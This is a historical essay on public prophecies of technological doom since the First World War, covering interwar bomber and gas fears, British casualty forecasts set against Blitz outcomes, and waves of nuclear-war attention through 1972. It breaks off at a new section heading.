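# Predictions of technological doom since the First World War, and how one feared technology has followed another

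## What counts as a technological doom prophecy

A technological doom prophecy is a public claim that a particular technology, or a trend in technology, will probably end civilisation or humanity within the lifetime of the people who hear it. Such claims have found large audiences in Western countries since the end of the First World War. Between the wars, people feared bombers carrying explosives and gas. After 1945 they feared nuclear bombs, from the late 1960s population growth and heavy industry, later global warming from fossil fuels, and since about 2022 artificial intelligence. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, traced this sequence in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) and remarked that demand for such apocalypses seems to far exceed supply. Civilisation's survival so far does not by itself settle whether the fears were mistaken, since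 some of the dangers were real and people worked hard to reduce them.

Everyday words such as "apocalypse" are too broad to identify technological doom prophecies, so this report needs a narrower term. Two scholars writing in The Conversation searched three large American newspapers from 1980 to 2023 for "apocalypse" and "apocalyptic". After removing articles on religion and entertainment, they still had 9,380 that touched on nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI.

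### The four parts of the definition

The cause must be a technology, meaning something people build or the combined effect of many things they build, so a comet or a plague does not qualify. A general technological trend also counts, because many people between the wars feared ever stronger weapons without naming a particular one.

The predicted outcome must be the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Collapse is very different from extinction because it leaves survivors who may rebuild, but both are far worse than an ordinary disaster, even one that kills millions.

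The predicted date must be within a few decades. In 1865 the physicist Rudolf Clausius theorised that the universe would end in "heat death", with no usable energy left. The idea inspired gloomy writing, but the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan notes in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) that it seemed too distant to be pressing. A distant date also protects the forecaster, because nobody who heard the claim will live to check it.

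Finally, the claim must reach a mass audience, which is the hardest part to establish. Opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so historians of earlier periods have to infer public feeling from newspapers, book sales, sermons and crowds.

### Four things that resemble it

Religious millenarianism is the belief that God will soon overturn the present order. Landau-Taylor regards popular Christian millenarian movements as the closest premodern match to fears of technological doom, but separates the two because the Christian movements expect Christ to bring about the change and a permanent utopia to follow. Rikke Peters, a historian of ideas interviewed in Science Norway's *We fear that science will wipe us out*, similarly says that religious doom comes with salvation for some, while many modern versions leave nothing behind.

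The distinction is unclear in at least one case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of those who warn of extinction by AI, holds that a superintelligent machine would by default exterminate humanity, but would create a permanent utopia if its makers got its goals exactly right. The older belief also persists. In a Pew survey of December 2022, which The Conversation cites, 39% of American respondents believed they were "living in the end times". Polling people only on whether the end is near will therefore count two different beliefs together.

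A technical risk estimate gives the probability of an event under stated assumptions. At the end of the eighteenth century, for example, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace judged a collision with a comet improbable, but added that the chance accumulates over long periods. Such an estimate can be sound even if the event never happens. A prophecy says that the event will probably happen soon, so it counts against the prophecy if the event does not.

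A conditional warning is a prediction that catastrophe will follow unless someone takes a specific action. Clement Attlee, then a Labour member of the British parliament, told the House of Commons in 1932 that "unless air warfare is restrained, civilisation will be wiped out". If governments had restrained air warfare, the survival of civilisation would not have counted against his claim. They did not, cities burned in the Second World War, and civilisation survived, so the claim was false as stated. When the speaker expects nobody to meet the condition, a conditional warning is effectively a prophecy.

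Like a doom prophecy, a moral panic about a new medium blames a technology, expects harm soon and often reaches a huge audience. But critics of comic books or television feared for the minds and manners of the young, and few of them expected cities to empty. Moral panics and doom prophecies differ only in the scale of the harm they predict, and a campaigner can move from one to the other in a sentence.

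### Prophecies that change their own outcome

Judging whether a prophecy failed is harder than checking whether the event occurred. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) used an imaginary solvent bank to explain why. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors withdraw so much money that it fails. The false rumour came true because people acted on it.

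Merton named the opposite case in a footnote. A "suicidal prophecy" changes behaviour so much that the predicted event does not occur. It is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. If a radio station forecasts a long traffic jam on a bridge at five o'clock, enough drivers may take another road to keep the bridge clear. The forecast would then be wrong, even though the jam might have formed if the station had not broadcast it.

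Merton confined both effects to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Both can occur with technology, because people decide whether to build and use it. A predicted technological catastrophe may not happen for at least two reasons: the danger was never as great as the prophet believed, or people acted on the warning and removed the danger.

The second explanation is open to abuse, because anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can offer it. Those who do should name the action that people took, show that the prophecy helped to prompt it, and give some reason to think the disaster would otherwise have happened. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that action, so informed people can agree on every event and still disagree about whether a prophecy failed.

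### Hard cases

#### The coal question

In Victorian Britain coal supplied most of the country's energy. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that this could not last at the same cost. Consumption was growing by a steady percentage, as population does, so each year's increase was larger than the last. If that continued for somewhat more than a century, the average mine would be 4,000 feet deep and ordinary coal would cost far more than the best coal of his day. He thought better engines would not help, because they made coal more profitable to use and so raised demand. Britain would have to accept poverty or watch its young people emigrate every year.

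Jevons was forecasting national decline. He expressly rejected the idea of furnaces going out over a depopulated country. In his preface, he wrote that the mines were "literally inexhaustible" and that fuel would become expensive but never run out. Others had been gloomier. In 1789 John Williams, a writer on minerals, imagined the future inhabitants of a coalless Britain living by fishing and hunting, though he gave no date.

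White (1991), in *Frightening the ‘Landed Fogies’*, reports that the book sold slowly at first, in 1865, and that the publisher then sent free copies to eminent people. One reached William Gladstone, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who cited the book in his 1866 budget as a reason to pay down the national debt. Landau-Taylor concludes that the coal question made "approximately no impression on the public".

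The historian Charles-François Mathis, in *King Coal Rules*, gives reason to qualify this. Newspapers took up Jevons's book in 1866, one trade journal wrote of a "coal panic", and the government appointed a Royal Commission, which reported in 1871 that even at Jevons's rate of growth there was enough coal for more than 300 years. The price of a ton in London then rose from 18.6 shillings in 1870 to more than 32 in 1873, and 7,000 to 8,000 people gathered in Nottingham to protest. Some educated observers took the shortage as proof that Jevons was right, but by Mathis's account the crowds wanted cheaper coal. So the public was certainly alarmed about coal, but mostly about its price that winter, and the fear of exhaustion remained largely a concern of the educated.

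Both of Merton's effects may have been at work, though the evidence for either is thin. Critics at a debate in 1878 accused Jevons's book of encouraging the speculation that drove prices up. The British economy began to use less energy per unit of output from the later 1870s, which leads Mathis to suggest that people may have heeded the calls to economize after all.

#### A novel of atomic war

H. G. Wells finished *The World Set Free* (1914) a year before the First World War. In the novel, aircraft drop atomic bombs during a ruinous world war, and a world government follows. The technology and the scale of destruction fit the definition. It is doubtful whether the date does, because Wells set his war in 1956 but later admitted to "a disposition to hedge" when dating his main events.

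Wells's novel doesn't count as a doom prophecy because of how people received it. The 1914 notices reprinted in HiLobrow's *The World Set Free* praise it as an exciting tale, with Sinclair Lewis calling it "a breathless story". Readers can enjoy a fictional catastrophe without expecting one. In his later preface, however, Wells gave a conditional warning in his own voice. He argued that keeping separate sovereign states in an age of science might "destroy our race altogether", and that world government was the way out.

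#### A scientist who says "possible"

In 1773 the French astronomer Jérôme Lalande said it was possible that a comet would one day strike the Earth or pass too close. According to Ampollini (2018), a historian of science, Parisians understood this to be likely and even imminent. Lalande had been due to read a paper on the subject to the Academy of Sciences on 21 April but did not. According to *Comets Which Have Approached Nearest to the Earth*, a chapter of an 1877 book on comets, the paper's title alone started a rumour that the world would end on 20 or 21 May, though the paper contained no such prediction.

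The same thing can happen with a technology as with a comet. Lalande had only estimated a risk, and the prophecy was the rumour that spread, so a prophecy can have a mass audience and no identifiable author. When the day passed quietly, that disproved the rumour but not Lalande's statement. Landau-Taylor objects that careful thinkers who speak only of possibilities are never publicly proved wrong, yet are often happy to lend their authority to popularisers who drop the caveats. He has a point about responsibility, but it gives no reason to count a cautious estimate as a failed prediction, and estimates and prophecies need separate records.

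### When such prophecies began

Landau-Taylor argues that mass fear of a technological apocalypse first appeared right after the First World War, when the fear that new weapons would destroy civilisation "abruptly dominated public discourse". He finds nothing comparable in the early Industrial Revolution, when only a few intellectuals saw how much machines would change, or after the 1860s, when railways and electric light had made progress visible to everyone.

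His evidence for a mass public is indirect, consisting of the League of Nations, the disarmament movement and quotations from authors and politicians. The passages he quotes at length date from 1930 to 1932, more than a decade after the armistice. He also concedes that most people in those years feared an unknown weapon at an unknowable date, and that fears of a specific technology with a deadline within one's own lifetime became usual only after 1945. Much interwar anxiety therefore only partly qualifies if "near date" is read strictly, although the politicians who expected the next war to end civilisation do qualify.

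The most serious rival for first place is the French lawyer Eugène Huzar. In April 1855, weeks before a great exhibition of machinery opened in Paris, he published a book whose title means "the end of the world through science". He argued that scientists learn only from experience, so they cannot foresee the effects of the growing powers science gives them, and sooner or later one of those powers will cause a global disaster. The possible causes he described included a substance that could set the oceans on fire and the billions of tons of carbon dioxide that industry would emit within a century or two. He wanted a world council to license dangerous projects, but expected it only to delay the end.

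The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz (2007) shows in *Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century* that every major French periodical reviewed Huzar's book, that it had gone through three editions by 1865, and that it inspired a series of sermons at Notre-Dame. Huzar therefore linked a technology to extinction and reached a sizeable readership, but he didn't predict that the disaster would come soon. He wrote that his book was "not for this century". The good reviews show that people found his idea interesting, but they aren't evidence that people were afraid.

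Other early cases fall short for different reasons. In 1844 Vladimir Odoevsky, a Russian prince, published a story in which technical progress leads to overpopulation and exhausted resources until, according to an essay in The Conversation, humanity blows up the planet, but it was fiction. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021) documents real dread of extinction among British intellectuals after Darwin, but they feared biological decline and wrote largely for one another. The return of Halley's comet in 1910 caused a mass scare tied to a specific date. Newspaper reports collected by Readex describe fears of poisoning or collision as ubiquitous by mid-May, and near Atlanta some 300 members of a sect barricaded themselves in a cave. Science set off the panic, according to the Science History Institute's podcast *The Disappearing Spoon*, but people feared a comet rather than a technology.

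Moynihan puts the turning point later than Landau-Taylor. In his chronology, the First World War led many intellectuals to consider that humanity might destroy itself, but the possibility seemed remote until nuclear weapons made it pressing. The two accounts are compatible because Moynihan traces the idea of extinction, while Landau-Taylor traces the fear of collapse. Landau-Taylor's claim holds only in a narrow form. Every part of the doom prophecy existed before 1914, and large crowds had already feared the end of the world on a given day, but no known earlier case combines all four parts.

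The table gives the sequence since then. Its dates, mostly from Landau-Taylor, mark roughly when each fear began to reach a wide public. A new row does not mean the previous fear had ended. The table omits fears that stayed mainly among specialists, such as runaway nanotechnology.

| From | Feared technology | Expected route to collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | New weapons, especially gas and the bomber | The next great war destroys civilisation |
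| 1945 | The atomic bomb | Explosions destroy the world's cities |
| 1950 | The "cobalt bomb" and nuclear fallout | Lasting radiation kills all life |
| 1968 | Modern farming and medicine, through population growth | Mass starvation |
| 1972 | Industrial growth | Resources run out and pollution poisons the Earth |
| 1980s | Nuclear weapons, through "nuclear winter" | Soot blocks sunlight and harvests fail |
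| Late 1980s | Fossil fuels | Warming makes the planet uninhabitable |
| 2022 to 2026 | Artificial intelligence | Machines pursuing their own goals exterminate humanity |

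## Poison gas and the bomber, 1918 to 1945

The fear that another great war would end civilisation grew out of two new weapons of the First World War, poison gas and the bomber. Germany began using poison gas in April 1915, and by 1917 its aeroplanes were bombing London. Both weapons were still crude in 1918 but were improving quickly. Most interwar predictions of collapse started from what they had done by the armistice and assumed that they would keep improving.

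### From the last war to the next

Winston Churchill set out this reasoning in "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", a magazine essay of September 1924. He wrote that if Germany had fought on into 1919, the Allies would have sent thousands of aeroplanes against its cities and used gases that only a secret mask could stop. The armistice interrupted this work, but he argued that every War Office had kept its data, so a new war would begin with improved versions of the weapons planned for 1919. He also imagined pilotless aircraft, deliberately spread disease, and a bomb the size of an orange with the force of a thousand tons of explosive. He concluded that mankind now had "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination".

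League of Nations officials reprinted Churchill's essay as a pamphlet in the United States, where more than 250,000 copies went out within two weeks, according to *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question* (Freeman, 2010). That is evidence of a large audience, but not of how many readers believed the essay. The League had good reason to promote it, since Churchill ended by calling the League the only path to safety. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) treats the essay as fatalistic, but this ending makes it a conditional warning.

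H. G. Wells made a similar argument from the political left. Harper quotes his prediction that mankind's failure to learn from the war would lead to more wars and finally to "complete extinction" or extreme degradation. His remedy was still world government, the subject of *The Salvaging of Civilization* (1921).

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane fits less easily among the prophets, although Harper includes him. In *Callinicus*, Haldane (1925) wrote that if people could use the forces inside the atom, only divine intervention would save humanity from annihilation. But he immediately added that this was remote, and guessed that the problem would still be unsolved when people were taking holidays on the moon. He greatly overestimated how long it would take to solve, and so made the danger seem more distant than it was.

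Haldane's main purpose was to defend gas as a fairly humane weapon. He wrote that mustard gas had caused 150,000 casualties in the British Army, of whom fewer than 4,000 had died. The official count for all gases was similar, according to The Trench, a website on chemical weapons, with 180,983 British soldiers gassed and at most 6,062 killed. These figures are a poor guide to the effects of a gas attack on a city, because most of the soldiers had respirators and civilians in 1925 had no masks. Haldane himself estimated that at least a quarter of the casualties died in the early attacks on men with poor masks or none.

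The most famous prophecy of the period came from Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader and a senior minister, in the House of Commons on 10 November 1932. Airminded (2007), a blog on the history of air power, reprints the whole speech and notes that people usually quote only a few lines, above all "The bomber will always get through". Baldwin argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town might have to search hundreds of cubic miles of sky, some of it cloudy, and could never put up enough aircraft to find them. He concluded that the only defence was to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy". He told the young men who would fight the next war that they alone would be to blame when "European civilization is wiped out, as it will be".

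Baldwin's one way out was that the young might refuse to use the weapon. Airminded's *It's that quote again* (2019) quotes a writer who used Baldwin's phrase to argue for a bigger air force, which could retaliate so heavily that no enemy would gain by attacking. According to *Discussion in the House of Commons*, a newspaper report of March 1933, Churchill agreed that air power might end either war or civilisation, but complained that Baldwin had alarmed people without offering a solution.

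Landau-Taylor thinks this fear took hold right after the armistice. The political scientist John Mueller, in a 1991 article excerpted in Roads to the Great War's *Was World War I Experienced as a Premonition of Apocalypse?* (2022), argues instead that most of the apocalyptic writing came in the 1930s, when a new war looked likely. He thinks people who hated war wanted to believe it would be cataclysmic because that belief might help prevent it. Mueller is probably right about most of the literature, although Churchill's pamphlet shows that the idea was circulating widely by 1924. His explanation works less well for military planners, who had no wish to abolish war and reached equally dire conclusions in private.

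### The Air Staff's multiplication

The Air Staff, the officers who directed Britain's air force, had to tell other departments how many casualties to expect. The official historian Richard Titmuss reconstructed their method in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950). The Air Staff multiplied the estimated weight of bombs an enemy could drop by the number of people each ton would kill or injure.

The Air Staff took its casualty rate from the German raids of the First World War. The raiders had dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton. The rate was higher in London, which was more crowded. Sixteen night raids on the capital in 1917 and 1918 killed 270 people and injured 818, and the Air Staff believed that the raiders had dropped 21 tons. That made 1,088 casualties, or about 52 per ton. In 1924 the Air Staff rounded this to 50, applied it to any densely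 populated area, and assumed that one casualty in three would die.

This was a weak basis, as Titmuss shows. Two raids accounted for over 40% of the casualties, and a single disaster at a printing works for 123. British anti-aircraft shells had caused another 130, and a rush to a shelter 28 more. The official history of the air war also put the bombs at 24.5 tons instead of 21. Without the 158 casualties that German bombs had not caused, and with the larger tonnage, the rate falls to about 38. It was also a mistake to hold the rate constant, since people would leave a city under heavy attack and later bombs would cause fewer casualties.

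Nobody revised the figure downwards. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where it had come from, but they kept multiplying by it. Meanwhile the estimated tonnage of bombs kept rising. In 1922 Lord Balfour, who chaired the government's main defence planning committee, spoke of 75 tons a day falling on London. By 1934 the Air Staff's estimate for an attack from Germany was 150 tons a day. Germany then built up its air force much faster than the Air Staff had expected, and in 1937 the Air Staff made a new estimate. It assumed Germany had 1,710 bombers that could carry 2,250 tons a day, subtracted a third for attacks on France, made further deductions for weather, losses and British defences, and arrived at 644 tons a day.

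The same year, the planning committee assumed an attack lasting sixty days and estimated that it would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At 50 casualties per ton, 1.8 million casualties would require 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, which is close to the Air Staff's estimate.

Officials acted on these numbers. The Home Office considered burying the dead in mass graves with lime, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber every month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. Titmuss says officials had a duty to plan for the worst, so reading the 600,000 as a plain prediction is a little unfair. But few people in government seem to have distinguished the worst case from the likely one.

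The public did not see the secret estimates, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. In June 1939 a pamphlet from the Air Raid Defence League predicted at least 200,000 casualties in crowded districts from 3,000 tons of bombs, or about 67 per ton. By October 1936 Lloyd's and the insurance companies had already decided to refuse cover against war damage. Their decision is better evidence that people believed in the danger than any novel or sermon, because it meant turning away business.

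### What the bombs did

The mass attack on London came in September 1940, a year after the war began. The table compares the 1937 forecast with Titmuss's figures for the whole war. The forecast's tonnage is the amount its casualty total implies, and the nationwide casualty rate is Titmuss's total casualties divided by his total tonnage.

| | Forecast for sixty days | Britain, 1939 to 1945 |
|---|---|---|
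| Tons of bombs | 36,000 | 71,000 |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 15 to 20 in large cities, about 4 nationwide |
| Share of casualties killed | One in three | One in five |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 | 60,000 |

The predicted death toll was ten times too high, even though Germany eventually dropped about twice the weight of bombs that the forecast implied. The main error was therefore in the casualties per ton. In large cities the true rate was about a third of the assumed one. The planners had also applied the London rate to every ton, but many bombs fell where few people lived. Smaller errors raised the forecast further, since injured people survived more often than expected.

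The Air Staff were also wrong about the pace of bombing. Shortly before the war they thought London might receive almost 10,000 tons of bombs in a fortnight, but German aircraft dropped less than that on the city in the entire war. The slower attack gave people time to adapt, which probably widened the error in the predicted casualty rate too.

Better evidence had reached the government before the war. In late 1938 the Home Office raised its multiplier to 72 casualties per ton, because 42 tons dropped on Barcelona that March had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. About six months later it received figures for almost the whole of the Spanish Civil War. They showed that 730 tons had been dropped on Barcelona, causing 17.2 casualties per ton, almost exactly the rate British cities later suffered. Titmuss could not find out whether the officials who needed this number ever saw it.

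The forecast may have been wrong partly because it prompted the government to build shelters and plan the evacuation of children. Titmuss credits these measures with part of the difference between forecast and actual casualties. In December 1940 the Ministry of Home Security surveyed several South London boroughs and found that only about half the people with a shelter nearby used it. The ministry estimated that deaths and serious injuries would have fallen by half if all of them had. Together these figures imply that the shelters had already prevented roughly a third of the casualties. Without them, the rate in large cities might have been 22 to 30 per ton, still far short of the forecast 50. Evacuation also saved people, but most of the gap seems to have come from a bad estimate.

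The planners also underestimated how many people would survive the bombing but lose their homes. They had concentrated on preparing for deaths, including the burial forms, and had not provided enough places for homeless people to sleep. For every civilian killed, bombs drove about 35 people out of their houses, and by June 1941 some 2,250,000 people had been homeless for at least a time.

### The panic that did not come

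Many officials expected bombing to do its worst damage by destroying morale. In 1924 the first committee on air raid precautions concluded that the psychological effect would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical one. The head of London's police later asked for about 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds expected to flee the city. In October 1938 eighteen psychiatric experts warned the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Based on the government's figures, that would mean three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurosis within six months.

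The psychiatrists had based their predictions on soldiers who broke down in the First World War. Civilians lacked the uniform, unit and discipline that held soldiers together, so the psychiatrists expected them to behave like frightened children, demanding food, warmth and safety at once.

Almost none of what was predicted happened. Titmuss reports that fewer patients attended hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses during the raids, that suicides fell, and that drunkenness dropped by more than half. People missed work mainly when their houses were damaged. Greater London lost about 12% of its civilian population during the year of the heaviest bombing, compared with 17% in the months around the outbreak of war, when no bombs were falling. Even in that first departure, only 45% of the expected number left under the official scheme, according to The Spectator (1950). Many families evidently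 feared the bombers less, or separation more, than the government had thought.

Some observers suspected that the illness was there but hidden. According to The Psychologist, Tom Harrisson, a founder of the social research group Mass-Observation, argued in 1941 that traumatised people were going to bed instead of seeing a doctor. A later review of the medical evidence, *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, found little sign that admissions for mental illness had risen appreciably, but left open whether strain had produced more physical complaints, such as indigestion without an ulcer. Even an increase in such complaints would be far less serious than acute panic among millions of people.

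The bombing was lighter than the psychiatrists had imagined, however. Titmuss concedes that the result might have been less reassuring if the attack had come as early and as heavily as people feared. Civilians in British cities endured months of bombing, but their endurance does not show how they would have behaved if ten times as many people had died.

### Treaties, world control and a pause in science

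In June 1925 governments negotiated the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Baldwin noted in 1932 that 28 countries had signed it, but he had no faith in it. He said that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Recent history gave his view some support. Before 1914 governments had renounced shells designed to spread poison gas, and in 1915 the Germans released it from cylinders instead.

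Harper points out that no side used gas on European battlefields in the Second World War, although Germany used it to murder civilians in extermination camps. The treaty's contribution to this battlefield restraint is doubtful. The Allies had prepared to retaliate with gas of their own and came close to using it in several theatres. Britain had also made 19.5 million filter containers for civilian gas masks by the end of 1937, which reduced what an enemy could expect to gain from a gas attack. Fear of gas helped to produce both the retaliatory weapons and the masks, so predictions of gas attacks are a better candidate for self-defeating prophecy than predictions about high explosive. However, nobody can show that there would have been gas raids on cities without these preparations.

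International control of aviation was the most popular remedy for the bomber. Attlee wanted to take civil aviation out of national hands, and Baldwin accepted the logic. He argued that a country without an air force could still convert its airliners into bombers, so abolishing air forces would work only if airliners were controlled too. The government proposed a study of the idea a week after his speech. Hansard (1933) records that by March 1933 Baldwin was assuring a member of parliament that international control must not hamper the development of civil flying. Airminded asks why a government in which he had so much influence did not press harder for the plan at the Geneva disarmament conference. No such control came into being, and Germany left the League in October 1933.

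Churchill showed the same gap between alarm and policy. Three months after warning that only the League could save mankind from ruin, he argued within the British government against accepting League obligations "of an unlimited character". He may have had good reasons, since he preferred regional agreements that countries would keep.

In September 1927 the Bishop of Ripon, Edward Burroughs, preached to scientists at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He suggested that people might be no less happy if physics and chemistry laboratories closed for ten years and the effort went into learning how human beings could live together. He was concerned with science in general more than with any one weapon, and he shared Churchill's earlier complaint that mankind's power had grown without a matching growth in virtue. The laboratories stayed open, and within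 ten years physicists had discovered the neutron, which later made the atomic bomb possible.

### A partly fulfilled prophecy

Much of what the interwar prophets had described did happen. A second great war came, and bombers burned cities across Europe and Japan. The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 European civilians between 1939 and 1945. British planners had expected that many deaths in Britain alone in two months. In August 1945 the United States used a bomb far more powerful than the one Churchill had imagined.

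But bombed populations did not panic on the predicted scale, their governments did not collapse as soon as the raids began, and civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor notes in Palladium that Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had larger populations about a decade after the war than before it. Survival was very uneven. The Jewish communities of much of eastern Europe were gone, although Germany had destroyed them through organised murder, which was not the danger Baldwin or the Air Staff had feared.

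Baldwin's prophecy was partly fulfilled, in that the danger was real and its early stages arrived, but his prediction of doom was false because civilisation did not collapse. The war did not confirm that prediction, since many people who never expected civilisation to end also expected a terrible war. His warning was still useful as a guide to action, because a family that believed him in 1938 and arranged to leave London would have been safer than one that dismissed him as an alarmist.

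When a prediction comes partly true, it is also hard for people to learn from the part that failed. Anyone who had feared the next war could point to the ruins, and the wrong casualty rate was buried in government files. According to Landau-Taylor, the doomsayers felt vindicated in 1945, and most thinkers came to assume that mankind would destroy itself and began asking when.

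## How attention to one danger rises and falls: nuclear war since 1945

Public alarm about nuclear weapons has come in waves since 1945. Americans, whose opinions pollsters have followed for most of that time, were alarmed for a few years after Hiroshima, again from 1954 to 1963, and again from about 1979 to 1987. Some of that alarm has returned since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the years between, most people hardly mentioned the subject. An attention cycle is the rise, peak and decline of public attention to a danger, measured separately from the size of the danger. Nuclear war is a good case for studying such cycles because the weapons have existed throughout.

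### Two models of the cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a five-stage cycle of attention to American domestic problems such as poverty and pollution. At first only some experts and interest groups worry about a problem, though it may already be at its worst. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people feel euphoric confidence that society can soon solve the problem. Next they learn what they would have to give up to solve it. Drivers cause much of the smog over cities, for example, but they do not want to give up their cars. Interest then declines as some people lose heart, others avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. Usually a newer issue is also competing for their attention by then. In the final stage the problem stays in the background and occasionally attracts interest again. It still gets more attention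 than it did before the public became alarmed, partly because the agencies and programmes founded at the peak tend to survive.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if only a minority suffered from it, if the social arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not, or was no longer, exciting in itself. Nuclear war does not meet the first condition, since it would threaten nearly everyone. But Downs's reason for that condition was that most people do not suffer enough from such problems to keep thinking about them. That reason also applies to nuclear war, because nobody suffers from a war that has not happened.

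In Palladium, Landau-Taylor describes a sequence specific to technological apocalypses. Intellectuals show that a technology could destroy civilisation if someone took it to its extreme, and they are usually right. Some of them then argue, on much weaker grounds, that this could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread a simpler and more frightening version. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the catastrophe, then loses interest, even though no one has refuted the argument or announced that the danger is over.

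The two models differ most over why attention falls. Downs expects people to turn away fairly quickly because solving the problem is costly and the subject grows dull, while Landau-Taylor expects this to happen after decades, when too many predictions have failed.

### Salience, likelihood, activism and danger

"Fear of nuclear war" can refer to several things that need not rise and fall together. Salience is how readily the danger comes to mind unprompted, which pollsters measure by asking people to name the country's most important problems without suggesting any. Stated likelihood is how probable people say nuclear war is when a pollster asks. Activism is what people do about it, such as joining organisations, marching or writing to politicians. The danger itself depends on how many weapons exist, how destructive they are, and how likely someone is to use them. Weapons can be counted,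 but nobody can directly measure the chance that someone will use them.

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) illustrated the difference by comparing the average American facing nuclear war to a friend who had cancer and about a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend understood the diagnosis and, when asked, admitted she was afraid. But she seldom thought about it, believed she could not change the odds, and went on living as before.

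Fiske based this comparison on more than fifty studies. People in a Pittsburgh sample put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in a Chicago sample at one in two. Most Americans expected to die if it came, yet they said they seldom worried about it, and most did nothing beyond telling pollsters that they favoured arms control. Their estimates of the likelihood of war therefore suggest much more fear than their level of activism does.

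### Two waves of alarm, 1945 to 1963

The first wave of concern began with scientists who had built the bomb. They founded the Federation of American Scientists, lobbied politicians and tried to educate the public. In 1946 Albert Einstein urged them to carry the facts of atomic energy "to the village square". David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, a study of campaigns against nuclear weapons, writes that broad concern lasted only a few years, until people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war.

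That timing fits poorly with Downs's view that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards. The public noticed the atomic bomb when only one country had any, and it had only a handful. By the time the first wave ended, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb (in 1949), and a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons had become possible.

The second wave was larger and lasted longer. *From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer (1984), traces its start to hydrogen bomb tests. In 1954 an American test series spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the site, with fatal results. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and in 1959 radioactive strontium began to show up in wheat and milk. This fallout gave people far from any battlefield their first reason to worry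 about nuclear weapons that nobody had used in war.

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, became the most important organisation campaigning against nuclear testing. It started in 1957 with newspaper advertisements and famous sponsors. In May 1960 it filled Madison Square Garden in New York, and 5,000 people then marched to the United Nations. Students and others who found SANE too cautious formed their own groups. Women Strike for Peace, which began in 1961, soon organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in sixty cities. The campaign had public support. In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to tests.

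The US government added to the alarm but also tried to limit it, because officials wanted people frightened enough to build shelters but not so frightened that shelters seemed pointless. In 1961 President Kennedy went on television to call for fallout shelters, and his administration distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. In 1959 Eisenhower's civil defence director had complained to the cabinet about *On the Beach*, a film in which the last people alive, in Australia, choose suicide over death from radiation. He said it produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and so discouraged people from preparing.

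In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Less than a year later they agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground nuclear tests, and the US Senate approved it on 24 September 1963. One conservative journalist wrote that the word of the day was "euphoria". Downs's model places euphoria near the beginning of the cycle, when people discover a problem and expect to solve it easily, but here it came at the end, when they thought governments had begun to solve the problem.

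### The silence after 1963

Attention then fell quickly. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons, which had surged in 1954, dropped steeply after 1963. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and the group disbanded.

The best-known evidence comes from polls. Boyer reports that 64% of Americans in 1959 listed war, "especially nuclear war", as the nation's most urgent problem, compared with 16% in 1965. He took these figures from two publications, so pollsters may not have asked the same question both times, and the 1959 answer also covered wars fought without nuclear weapons. Concern clearly fell, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63% of respondents mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned nuclear war.

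People still believed that a nuclear war could happen. When the electricity failed across the north-eastern United States on the evening of 9 November 1965, many quickly concluded that one had started.

The arms race continued. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, though this exaggerates the increase somewhat because the earlier period included the temporary halt. Some of the weapons were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. American engineers also learned to put up to sixteen warheads on one missile and aim each at a separate target, which is better evidence of the trend than the number of tests. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, capped the number of missile launchers for five years but did not stop either side from fitting more warheads to each missile.

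The arsenals became more dangerous while attention fell, and a nuclear war in 1972 would probably have killed more people than one in 1962. It is harder to say whether the overall danger grew, because the superpowers were also getting on better and war was probably less likely to begin. Boyer, a severe critic of public apathy, concedes that the decline in fear had "a certain rational basis", since nuclear war did seem less likely in the decade after the Cuban crisis than during it.

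### Explaining a sudden loss of interest

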